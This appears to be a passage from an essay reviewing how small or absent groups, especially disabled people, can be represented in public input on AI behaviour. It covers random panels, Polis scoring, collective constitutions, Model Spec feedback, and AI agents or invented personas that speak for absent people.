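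Patients still have little say in whether a particular person may join the transplant waiting list. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* (2025) summarises a medical journal article that criticises hospitals for excluding patients and their families from this decision.

### When a random panel misses a group

UNOS knew who its patients were from its waiting list. AI companies rarely have a list of the people a rule affects, so they tend to start by sampling the general population.

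Suppose 2 per cent of people belong to an affected group. A random panel of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them (0.98^100), and about a 40 per cent chance of including no more than one. If the panel includes two members of the group, the expected number, and splits into ten tables, at least eight tables will deliberate without a member of the group.

Chance can also give large groups too many or too few seats. *No Stratification Without Representation* (2019), a post by one of the researchers behind a paper of that name, uses the example of the 99-member Irish citizens' assembly. If the organisers had ignored gender, about 15 per cent of random panels would have had at most 45 women. Organisers can prevent this by stratifying, which means filling a fixed number of seats at random from each gender. But this works only for characteristics that they think of and can ask about.

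Even a panel that matches the population on every characteristic can leave people out, as de Raaij, Procaccia and Psomas (2025) show in *Does Representation Guarantee Welfare?* They assume that each characteristic adds a fixed amount to what a person gains from a policy. The table adapts one of their examples to a population of four people.

| Person | Gain from policy A | Gain from policy B |
|---|---|---|
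| Disabled, well off | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Not disabled, poor | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Disabled, poor | 0 | 0.25 |
| Not disabled, well off | 1 | 0.75 |

A panel of the first two people matches the population in that half its members are disabled and half are poor, but nobody on it is both. If the panel wants to do the best it can for whoever is worst off, it will choose policy A, which gives each panel member at least 0.5. However, policy A leaves the poor disabled person with nothing, and she would have done better under policy B.

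This problem does not arise if the panel cares only about the average gain, because under the assumption about gains, a panel that matches the population on each characteristic always has the same average gain as the population. The two averages can differ once people who do badly receive extra weight. De Raaij and colleagues prove that the possible error is much smaller if the panel also matches the population on every pair of characteristics, such as being both disabled and poor.

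They then checked whether organisers could do this in practice, using data from one citizens' assembly in Western Europe and three in Australian states. For two assemblies, they could find a panel of the existing size that roughly matched on every pair, and for a third, the panel would have had to be slightly smaller. The fourth had too few volunteers, and they were too unrepresentative.

This is good advice for large groups but does little for small ones. If one in ten members of a 2 per cent group is poor, their proportional share of a 100-seat panel is a fifth of a seat. The assumption that gains add up also excludes some of the most important cases. A wheelchair user too poor to buy a ramp may be worse off than the separate effects of poverty and disability would suggest.

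In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto suggest combining several mini-publics to make up for such failures. For the disability rule, the developer could hold a general panel and a smaller one for people with spinal injuries, then require each to respond to the other's conclusions.

### How Polis scores agreement

Much larger exercises are possible if participants vote online instead of meeting. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used this method to write principles for a language model. Anthropic described the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023):

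1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants used Polis, an online platform where, as Lazar and Manuali (2024) explain in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, people post short statements and vote anonymously on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.
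3. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the organisers kept statements that both groups supported.
4. Staff removed duplicates, merged similar statements and reworded the rest as principles that Anthropic could use in training.
5. Anthropic trained one model on this public constitution and another on its own, then compared them.

The two constitutions overlapped by about half. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that touches on AI governance, reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The survey concludes that companies have explored such democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

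In 2024 Anthropic adopted one result, adding a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and crediting this research. The public's version had included a principle about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, which had no close match in Anthropic's own constitution. Most of the people who voted for the public's version were presumably not disabled, so this is a case of successful virtual representation. But the principle is too general to help a developer decide whether an assistant should start with condolences when it talks to the woman on the ward.

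*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since principles chosen by most participants would govern the model even when it talks to people who rejected them. Polis partly guards against this with a score called group-informed consensus, which is high only if every opinion group tends to support a statement.

Polis calculates each group's rate of agreement as (agree + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplies the rates. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme rate. A group with no votes gets a rate of 1/2.

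Suppose 1,000 people vote on the statement "The assistant should always begin with sympathy when a user mentions a disability". Two of the 20 voters with a severe disability agree, as do 784 of the other 980, so overall agreement is 78.6 per cent. The statement's score in Polis depends on how the software has grouped the voters.

| Opinion groups | Rate in first group | Rate in second group | Score |
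|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 affected people form their own group | 785/982 = 0.80 | 3/22 = 0.14 | 0.11 |
| The affected people are split evenly between two groups of 500 | 394/502 = 0.78 | 394/502 = 0.78 | 0.62 |

The votes are the same in both rows, but the affected people's objection lowers the score to 0.11 in the first and barely changes it in the second. The second case is more likely because Polis forms groups from votes on all the statements, and disabled people disagree about politics, religion and free speech much as everyone else does. Agreeing about one statement is unlikely to put twenty of them in a separate group.

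An organiser could fix this by privately asking participants whether they have a disability and calculating the disabled participants' rate separately. That would give disabled participants something like a veto, but it would not do much to help them get their own ideas adopted. If all 20 of them supported a statement and only 40 per cent of the other participants did, the score would be about 0.38.

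Polis also does not ask participants to discuss anything. Someone who disagrees with a statement can post another, but she cannot ask the people who voted for the first what they had in mind, and they may never see her reply.

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

For its 2025 exercise, OpenAI recruited participants who could read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each one, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

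OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's post, lists some of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician, as long as the content does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.
- **Refused:** Many participants wanted models to write more political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.
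- **Deferred:** A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow it but said it needed more work on safeguards.

The refusal seems reasonable, because participants judged one conversation at a time and had no occasion to consider what would happen if millions of people asked for the same thing. But the participants could not challenge the decision, which is Farrell's complaint about such exercises. OpenAI also did not ask them whether its proposed changes matched what they had meant.

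OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd and did not design the exercise to find what a small group needs. Each prompt also had few reviewers, about 17 on average in the cleaned data. If those 17 people were a random sample, there was about a 71 per cent chance that none of them belonged to a given group making up 2 per cent of the population.

Participants could rank only the answers they saw. Phillips raised the same difficulty about women who had no part in drawing up the options. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that language models' candidate answers are often so similar that people's rankings miss the main ways values vary around the world. The researchers therefore generated deliberately dissimilar answers and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. OpenAI also tried to vary its answers by asking a model to simulate different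 opinions, but this helps only if the model can produce the answer an affected group would have wanted.

Written explanations can reveal some of what rankings miss. To turn the feedback into proposals, OpenAI tried having a researcher read participants' preferences and suggest changes, and separately had a reasoning model look for patterns of disagreement and test possible changes automatically. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI acknowledged that heavy automation might make the process less legitimate because people would find it harder to understand. Lazar and Manuali go further, arguing that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, though they think the models could improve informal public debate.

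*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in January 2026, used more of what the same participants had written. Participants had rated six prepared criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The researchers released about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They present the data as a way to study disagreement and measure how models behave, not as a set of changes to the Model Spec.

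The full version gives individuals a surprising amount of weight. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it counts as much as a prepared criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average. But participants didn't see the criteria others added, so they couldn't be persuaded by them.

A shorter list keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this list "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. For example, one prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes a request for Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, and another to leave religion out unless the user asks, but the shorter list omits both.

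In a test with 982 people, both versions matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers in about three quarters of comparisons. The researchers take this to mean that the short version preserves most of the useful information. That may be true for predicting the crowd's ranking, but the test measures agreement with the average, so it cannot show what a small group lost.

### Asking communities and modelling juries

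*STELA* (2024), a study led by Stevie Bergman and Nahema Marchal at Google DeepMind, started from particular groups instead of the whole population. The researchers held discussions with four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African American people and Asian American people. Participants discussed what was wrong with text written by language models and helped develop rules from their objections. The researchers concluded that such discussions can bring out "latent" views about how a model should behave. These views are close to what Mansbridge calls uncrystallized interests.

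*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, describes a system for classifying content, such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. It learns to predict how each rater would respond, rather than the majority's label. The person using it then specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system selects raters who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines them. When the researchers asked content moderators to choose juries, their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

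Jury learning makes a developer state openly how much weight each group gets, and it can apply that choice to millions of comments. But the choice may achieve little, because four jurors from an affected group who consider a comment toxic are still outvoted if the other eight disagree.

The modelled jurors also never meet, and they cannot object to the question itself. A developer who asked a modelled jury whether a list of losses was harmful would get an answer, but would not learn that the assistant had failed to mention housing, which a STELA group could point out. But a discussion among a few dozen people cannot settle millions of cases, and its results depend on who came.

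A developer could use both methods. Disabled people could first discuss some of the assistant's answers and decide what raters should look for. A larger and more varied group of disabled raters could then apply those standards to many answers, and the developer could train a jury model on their ratings. The developer would need to repeat the discussion when the assistant gained new features, since the jury model would be based only on what the raters had already judged.

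### Having a seat without having influence

Members of a group can be present and still say very little. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker put 470 people into 94 groups of five. Each group discussed how to redistribute money its members would earn in a later task. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority vote or unanimously.

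In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared under majority rule when women greatly outnumbered men, and under unanimous rule when there were few women. A likely explanation is that a majority can ignore one or two women unless it needs their votes. Members also tended to regard people who spoke more as more influential.

The researchers controlled both the composition of the groups and the decision rule, so the results are good evidence that both matter. They may not fully apply to disabled people, or to panels with a trained moderator who invites quiet members to speak. Still, the finding is worrying for a small group, because if it has two members spread among ten tables, each is usually the only one at her table, and most panels decide by majority or supermajority.

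A group can also lose influence when a panel decides what to ask the experts. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) studied deliberations in which every participant may propose a question but there is time for only a few, in *Question the Questions*. They used justified representation, a fairness standard from voting theory. Under this standard, if *n* people take part and the experts will answer *k* questions, any group of at least *n/k* people with similar concerns should get at least one question that represents them.

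With 200 participants and 10 questions, a group needs 20 people to have this guarantee. A 2 per cent group would have about four, which is too few. A stricter standard can protect smaller groups. In past forums on generative AI, the best sets of questions protected groups about a fifth to three tenths of the usual size, which would mean four to six people here. De and colleagues also found that algorithms generally chose more representative sets than human moderators did. However, the researchers had to estimate how much each participant would value a question from its similarity to the one that participant had proposed, so a group whose members worded the same worry differently might still get no question about it.

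For the disability rule, it would be simpler to reserve one or two questions for disabled participants. The moderator could also ask them to respond before a table votes, and the developer could require the panel to record any objection they still hold. These steps don't guarantee that the other participants will agree with them.

### Meeting separately first

A case study gives some support to Mansbridge's suggestion that members of a group meet on their own before facing a wider audience. Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond examined a civic forum on municipal broadband for people from disadvantaged groups in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (2009). Participants learned about the subject and considered a range of views, and outside organisations took their conclusions seriously. The researchers did not find that the participants had simply pushed each other towards a more extreme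 position, the danger Dryzek and Niemeyer warn about.

This was one forum, with no comparable mixed group to measure it against. Organisers can reduce the risk by inviting members who disagree and giving them the same expert evidence that the main panel will hear.

Suppose ten people with spinal injuries meet twice before the developer's panel begins. They would probably find out early that they disagree about whether they want to hear statistics, and might propose that the assistant ask users whether they want figures before giving any. If they had been seated at ten different tables from the start, the others at each table would have heard only one of their views.

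When the group joins the main panel, each of its ten members can sit at a different table and explain the proposal and the disagreement behind it. They would also find it easier to argue for the proposal, knowing that nine other people had reached the same conclusion.

### What selection costs the people selected

Seating one member of a group at each of ten tables gives the group ten of the panel's 100 seats. If the group makes up 2 per cent of the population and the panel votes on the result, the group would have five times its proportional share of the votes. The organisers could avoid this by keeping the extra seats for the discussion but giving those members' votes less weight in the count. They would need to explain this in advance, because some members may feel that the developer wants their stories but does not trust their judgment.

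The extra seats also mean extra work for the group, since each member would be more than five times as likely as anyone else to be needed for a panel. The burden grows if every AI company runs one. In 1994 the psychologist Amado Padilla used the term "cultural taxation" for a similar burden on academics from ethnic minorities, whose universities expected them to sit on committees and explain their group to colleagues. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, argues that contributing to AI systems is often work, which developers should recognise and pay for.

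Payment does not make up for every burden of taking part. Kidney patients at the hearings told strangers intimate details about their health, and members of a panel on spinal injury would have to do the same. Some people find this worthwhile, particularly if it changes the rule, while others find it exhausting or come to resent being invited only to talk about their injury. Organisers also have to ask applicants about their health to recruit such a panel, and a question that seems harmless to an organiser may put off people who have lost jobs or insurance after answering a similar one.

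These burdens are a reason to invite people only on questions that published standards and earlier consultations do not answer. If the participants agree, the developer could also publish what they said so that the next company does not have to ask them again.

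## AI systems that speak for absent people

An AI stand-in could spare people much of this work, because nobody would have to travel to a panel or describe their injury to strangers. It could also attend all of every company's panels. Stand-ins differ in whose views they represent. Some are language models prompted to speak as a member of an absent group. Others are based on an interview with one person and speak for that person. A model can also express a discourse, a shared way of thinking about an issue, without speaking for anyone in particular.

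### Inventing the missing people

Therapists sometimes ask a client to talk to an empty chair as if an absent person were sitting in it. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, describe a tool that does something similar for a group discussing policy. They had watched a student assembly in which participants had to play set characters and struggled to speak convincingly for them. Their tool gives the job to a language model:

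1. Software transcribes the discussion as it happens.
2. The model reads the transcript and a short description of the topic, then invents three absent people whom the decision might affect. Each has a race, gender, income, occupation, political leaning and life story.
3. The group chooses one of the three, and the model writes what that person would disagree with and what the discussion has left out.
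4. The model can also write a question that the person might ask an expert.

Fulay and Roy tried the tool with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their university more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and no staff took part. In four small groups, the students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts and another half hour using the tool. It often invented a local business owner or a member of the university's facilities staff.

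The students thought the tool was good at starting discussion about missing perspectives (an average rating of 6.2, apparently out of 7). They rated its questions lower, at 5.4, and some found them too general. Still, two groups asked the experts about the effects on small businesses. After the assembly, the students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions as well, and there was no control group.

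Only the students and their facilitators evaluated the tool, so the trial does not show whether real business owners or facilities staff would have raised the same points. The facilities staff worked on the same campus and could have been asked. One student warned that the tool might become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested that it list missing points instead of inventing people. Others liked the life stories because they made the concerns feel real.

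Invented life stories need care because they can make an argument more persuasive without making it better justified. They are not testimony. For the disability rule, the tool might invent a roofer with a spinal injury who asks whether the assistant could help him find somewhere to live. The question is useful even though the roofer does not exist. But if the roofer then says he would have wanted to hear the statistics, the staff have learned nothing about what injured people want.

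### Whether a prompted model sounds like a member

The roofer's opinions would come from training text that may have been written mostly by outsiders. In studies involving 3,200 people and 16 identities, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested whether models that speak as a member of a group sound more like its members or like outsiders imitating them (*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, 2024).

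Members of each group answered questions in their own words, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four language models then answered after being prompted to take on the same identity. One question was about what it is like to belong to the group in American society, and two others were about subjects on which identity might affect people's views, such as immigration.

Wang and colleagues compared the answers in six ways, including shared wording and similarity in meaning. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for one question and 48 for two. The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

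| Identity given to the model | Life in the group (of 24) | Views on other subjects (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

If there were no real difference, we would expect fewer than one such result among the 24 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since six of them use the same answers, but chance is unlikely to explain 18. On the other subjects, the models also sounded more like outsiders when they spoke as women (26 of 48) or as members of Generation Z (27 of 48). The pattern did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, because identity made little difference to those answers.

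When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Presumably few blind people would start with that. An outsider trying to sound blind might well start with it, because blindness is the only thing they know about the character.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how models learn. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a model seldom learns which texts came from blind people. Text that mentions blindness may just as easily come from sighted people. The same explanation could apply to white people, who rarely mention being white, though others do. The problem therefore extends beyond groups that face discrimination, but it probably harms those groups more, because others have often spoken for them already.

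The researchers also found that models make members of a group seem more alike than they are. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, and the most likely answer leaves out the views of unusual members. A developer who asks a model 20 times what people with spinal injuries want may therefore get much the same opinion each time.

Two remedies helped but did not solve these problems. One was raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied. The other was giving the model a name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of a label such as "Black man". Names cannot help with the disability rule, because no name indicates that someone has a spinal injury.

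All four models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, which may imitate group members better. The category of impaired vision also included colour-blind people, whose lives differ a good deal from those of blind people. A developer could repeat the test with its own model, comparing its answers with those of 100 people with spinal injuries and 100 non-disabled people imitating them. If the model's answers resembled the imitators' answers, the developer might as well ask the rehabilitation doctor, who has met patients.

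### An agent that works for one person

Low, Duys and colleagues built and studied Habermolt, a public website where each AI agent speaks for a particular user (*HABERMOLT*, 2026). The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. When it joins a discussion, it writes a short opinion on the user's behalf and ranks statements that might serve as the group's joint position. It can also propose a statement. The site combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs.

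If users send their agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews them about the topic. They can also let it choose discussions and write opinions from its notes while they do something else. Either way, they can later edit the notes, the opinion or the ranking, tell the agent to rewrite the opinion, or withdraw it. The site then recalculates the result.

Such an agent has no body, but it can pass tests that the six disabled advisers fail. If a woman with a spinal injury sets up an agent, she has authorized it to speak for her. She can read what it said in her name, correct it and dismiss it. This is formal representation in Pitkin's sense, which does not depend on resemblance.

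An agent speaks only for the person who set it up. If 300 disabled people set up agents, the developer would hear from only those 300, who might be more comfortable with technology than most. Their agents could not consent to a rule on behalf of disabled people in general.

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The site sends each user a weekly email about the agent's action that another model rates most likely to misrepresent them. But correcting the agent's notes affects only future opinions, so users have to find and fix the old ones themselves.

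Users have some reason to look at the opinions that agents write for them. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score about 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

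The sample included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who agree to be interviewed may differ from those who do not. But the result suggests that when an agent's notes do not cover a subject, the model gives its own usual answer. An agent with notes on a woman's views on taxes and transport should ask her what she would have wanted to hear three weeks after her accident, not guess.

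The joint statements are also hard to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, using other AI models as judges. The site's own method produced the statements that best fitted the agents' opinions, but they scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A developer cannot tell from a statement that everyone can accept, such as "The assistant should treat disabled users with respect", whether the assistant should begin with condolences.

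### Speaking directly or through an agent

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test from Google DeepMind. The agents also begin with an interview, then discuss a policy under aliases, each sending one message per round. Another AI agent drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

In early trials, agents speaking for invented people discussed how to govern large groups of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore switched to a task that required trade-offs, in which the agents divided a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

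For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three procedures in random order:

- **Speaking directly.** The participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people.
- **Speaking through an agent.** An agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the discussion.
- **Informing a single AI.** One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, also using invented interviews with four other people.

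When participants compared the three on a scale from 1 to 10, speaking directly averaged 7.6, the agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Their fairness ratings for speaking directly and speaking through an agent did not differ significantly, and both seemed fairer than the single AI.

Anthis and colleagues calculate that the agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking directly, based on a questionnaire that participants completed after each procedure. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for participants' final comparison of the three procedures, and 40 per cent for ratings they gave during the procedures. The agent did better than the single AI on every measure, but how much of the gap it closed depends on the measure.

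Participants generally thought their agent had represented their views accurately, and taking these judgments into account explained almost none of the remaining gap. Making the agents more accurate might therefore do little to close it.

People may value speaking for themselves. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more after speaking directly, by 15.4 percentage points on average compared with 13.9, which may fit Mill's view that taking part educates people. But some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents and were glad to have one of their own.

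Participants did not discuss anything with other humans, and they were evenly divided when the researchers asked them to compare an agent with such a discussion. Each agent also represented only one person, so the study cannot show whether disabled people would accept an agent that represented their group. People may also mind being absent more from a discussion of how others should talk about them and their bodies than from one about how to divide a research budget.

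### Which agents have the most influence

Giving everyone an agent does not give everyone equal influence. In a separate experiment with 5,947 discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that invented people gave their agents. They measured influence by how close the final budget was to what each person wanted. Suppose a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 per cent for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, and half their sum is 20, so the budgets are 80 per cent similar.

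Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Exaggerating the figures helped less than stating them plainly. Agents that spoke later also did better, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 did better than those running on four other models.

These differences could hurt the woman on the ward. Someone who knows the system might tell their agent to write at length and refuse compromises, while a tired patient might give only a short interview. Organisers could limit the length of messages and use the same model for everyone, but they would also need to interview hesitant people more patiently. In the experiment with humans, 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried that people might manipulate such a system.

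Instructing agents to argue in different styles, ranging from personal stories and emotional appeals to structured logic, did not significantly change their influence (*p* = 0.568). With nearly 6,000 discussions, a large effect would probably have shown up.

This result mainly suggests that a personal story may have no special influence in a discussion among AI agents. It is weak evidence against the value of testimony in general, because the hearers were AI agents and the stories belonged to people who did not exist. The agents could not judge whether a speaker had been through what she described, or feel awkward about ignoring her. Kalla and Broockman found that exchanging stories did make a difference when canvassers talked to human voters.

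### Following instructions or using judgment

An agent may have to respond to a proposal that its user never considered. It can then act as what political theorists call a delegate, by predicting what she would say, or as a trustee, by judging what would be best for her. Burke favoured trustees, and told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his effort.

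Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles by having models vote on policies for 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted each person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the person in the short and long term. One version then combined the two scores:

*overall score = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score*

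Suppose a model scores a "yes" vote at 40 for the short term and 80 for the long term, and a "no" vote at 60 and 50. If α, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, "no" wins by 58 to 48. If α is 0.2, "yes" wins by 72 to 52. The formula is neutral between policies, but the scores come from the model, so the model's biases can affect the result.

In the experiments, GPT-4o's votes on disputed issues matched the model's own default position 63 per cent of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83 per cent when it acted as a trustee concerned with the long term. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent to 92 per cent.

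On issues where experts largely agree, such as limiting carbon emissions, the trustees moved towards the experts. Support for limiting emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit. But the models' default positions already matched the experts' on these issues, so the trustees may just have been moving towards their own opinions again. The voters were invented and the models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today.

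For the disability rule, this is a reason to keep an agent close to what its user said. An agent acting as a trustee might decide that hearing the statistics early is good for its user in the long run, when that is just the model's default answer for anyone. The Model Spec's warning about deciding what someone "really" wants also applies here. If a new proposal comes up, the agent could say that it does not know her view and ask her before the group decides.

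### Giving a model a discourse to voice

Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed representing discourses instead of people, which left room for a speaker that is not a person. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* explores this possibility with data from real citizens' assemblies. It aims to model the patterns of reasoning that assembly members showed and test whether a language model can reproduce them. Unlike an invented persona, such a stand-in would start from what real people thought.

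Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes a small trial of a similar design. It used ratings that assembly members had given to statements about an issue before they discussed it:

1. A statistical procedure sorted the members into five clusters with similar ratings.
2. A language model turned the five statements that most distinguished each cluster into a short description of a viewpoint, without mentioning age, gender or occupation.
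3. A second model tried to work out the statements from the description. If it could not identify at least three, the first model rewrote the description.
4. Five agents, each with one of the descriptions, discussed the issue.

In a Swiss assembly on health care, the largest cluster had 21 members and the smallest had one. Each cluster got one agent, so a lone dissenter's view got as much representation as one shared by 21 people. This could help small minorities, but only if the original assembly, which had just 56 members, included them. The lone dissenter also did not choose the agent and had no way to correct it.

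### Do groups of models disagree enough?

Flechtner mainly argues that groups of AI agents lack the differences in perspective that make deliberation worthwhile. The evidence comes from 1,980 trials with groups of five agents, on 12 topics that human assemblies had discussed. A third of the trials had no discussion and served as a comparison. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and were much newer than those in Wang and colleagues' study.

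Flechtner judges the results with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. It measures whether people who share reasons also favour the same policies. For each pair of members, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their rankings of the policies. They average the gap between the two correlations over all pairs, double that average and subtract the result from 1.

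If two people's correlation is 0.8 on the considerations and 0.3 on the policies, the gap is 0.5 and the pair scores 0. If it is −0.4 on both, there is no gap and they score 1. The index therefore rewards a group whose members understand what they disagree about, rather than one whose members agree.

The table compares human groups with AI groups whose prompt explained what good deliberation involves. For quality, the AI figure also includes groups with a simpler prompt, and the human figure comes from a separate European poll.

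| Measure | Human groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between members before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that difference afterwards | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Quality of the discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain on the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |

The AI agents were about as respectful as humans and gave reasons about as well, but their initial views differed only a third as much as the humans' did. Only the human members moved closer together as they talked. The agents' small gain on the index was not reliable across topics. It was largest for a practical question about a bridge and negative for Swiss health care and begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. In the transcripts, agents tended to develop different parts of the same position instead of defending opposing ones.

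An organiser reading such a transcript might be impressed by its balance and not notice that nobody had disagreed. The study's design partly explains this result. In most groups, all five agents used the same model and instructions, and the researchers set the temperature to zero, so the agents' answers were likely to be similar. Groups that mixed models started with somewhat larger differences, at about 9.5.

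Flechtner also applies the criticism to Habermolt, but it fits a simulated assembly better, because an agent that has interviewed someone can draw on that person's particular views. Still, the similar opinions on Habermolt and the quick agreement in DeepMind's early trials suggest that interviews and character descriptions do not always overcome the tendencies the models share.

The small trial with viewpoint descriptions is a fairer test of this. The agents started further apart than humans do, at 27.7, but their score on the index did not improve. They came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy rankings hardly moved, whereas rankings in human assemblies moved more. The trial had only 60 discussions on three topics, and the agents had instructions to hold their viewpoint consistently, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

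Flechtner also cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), who gave the same kind of survey to 54 models and compared their answers with those of 526 assembly members. The models scored 0.18 on average and the humans 0.34, but humans consistently outperformed only 23 of the models. The other 31 did about as well as the humans, so the study only weakly supports the claim that models in general cannot reason from an absent group's point of view.

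Flechtner concludes that AI systems should support human deliberation without taking part as independent voices. They could translate, summarise information or prompt people to consider something they had missed. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) similarly argue that AI should make it easier for citizens to deliberate and should not replace their judgment. Under both views, the Empty Chair could list concerns for a panel to look into, but the panel could not treat the invented roofer's approval as a disabled person's.

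### Partners in deliberation

The political theorist Lowry Pressly thinks that even a perfect machine would be unsuitable as a partner in democratic deliberation. Pressly (2026), in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a workshop draft, imagines a publicly owned system that is as knowledgeable, patient and fair as anyone could wish. It would still differ from a fellow citizen in several ways:

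- Two citizens could have been born in each other's place, and knowing this helps them take each other's reasons seriously. Nobody could have been born a computer program.
- The user can close the program whenever she likes, but it cannot do the same to her, so they do not meet as equals.
- Citizens have to live under the laws they discuss and can be punished for breaking them, while a program cannot be punished.
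- Citizens share a world. When a discussion ends, the people who disagreed with you are still there.

Pressly also worries that people who get used to a quick and reasonable machine may lose patience with other people, who can be slow, stubborn or confused. The evidence for this prediction is so far indirect, but the effect would matter for disabled people. Staff who have spent a month with an articulate stand-in might find a real panel member tiring if she is angry or has a speech impairment, even though she may be the one who knows what is wrong with the rule.

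The argument concerns citizens who deliberate as equals, not representatives in an assembly, so it does not apply directly to a company's advisory panel. It also has less force against an agent that works for one person. The woman who instructs the agent shares a world with the other participants and will live with the rule. If she can read what they said and answer them, the agent is closer to a messenger than a partner. No real person instructs the invented roofer, so the objections apply to him in full.

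Defenders of AI stand-ins can reply that without them, often nobody would speak for absent people. Anthis and colleagues point out that agents could join many more discussions than people have time for, including technical ones that would require training. The woman on the ward cannot attend a panel three weeks after her accident, but she might manage a ten-minute interview. It is then fairer to compare her agent with having no representative than with an ideal panel.

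This reply is good when the organisers have really tried to include people. It is weaker as an argument for a general policy, because an easy stand-in gives organisers less reason to try. It also does little to justify using invented characters, since a list of missing points could fill much of the same gap without suggesting that anyone had spoken.

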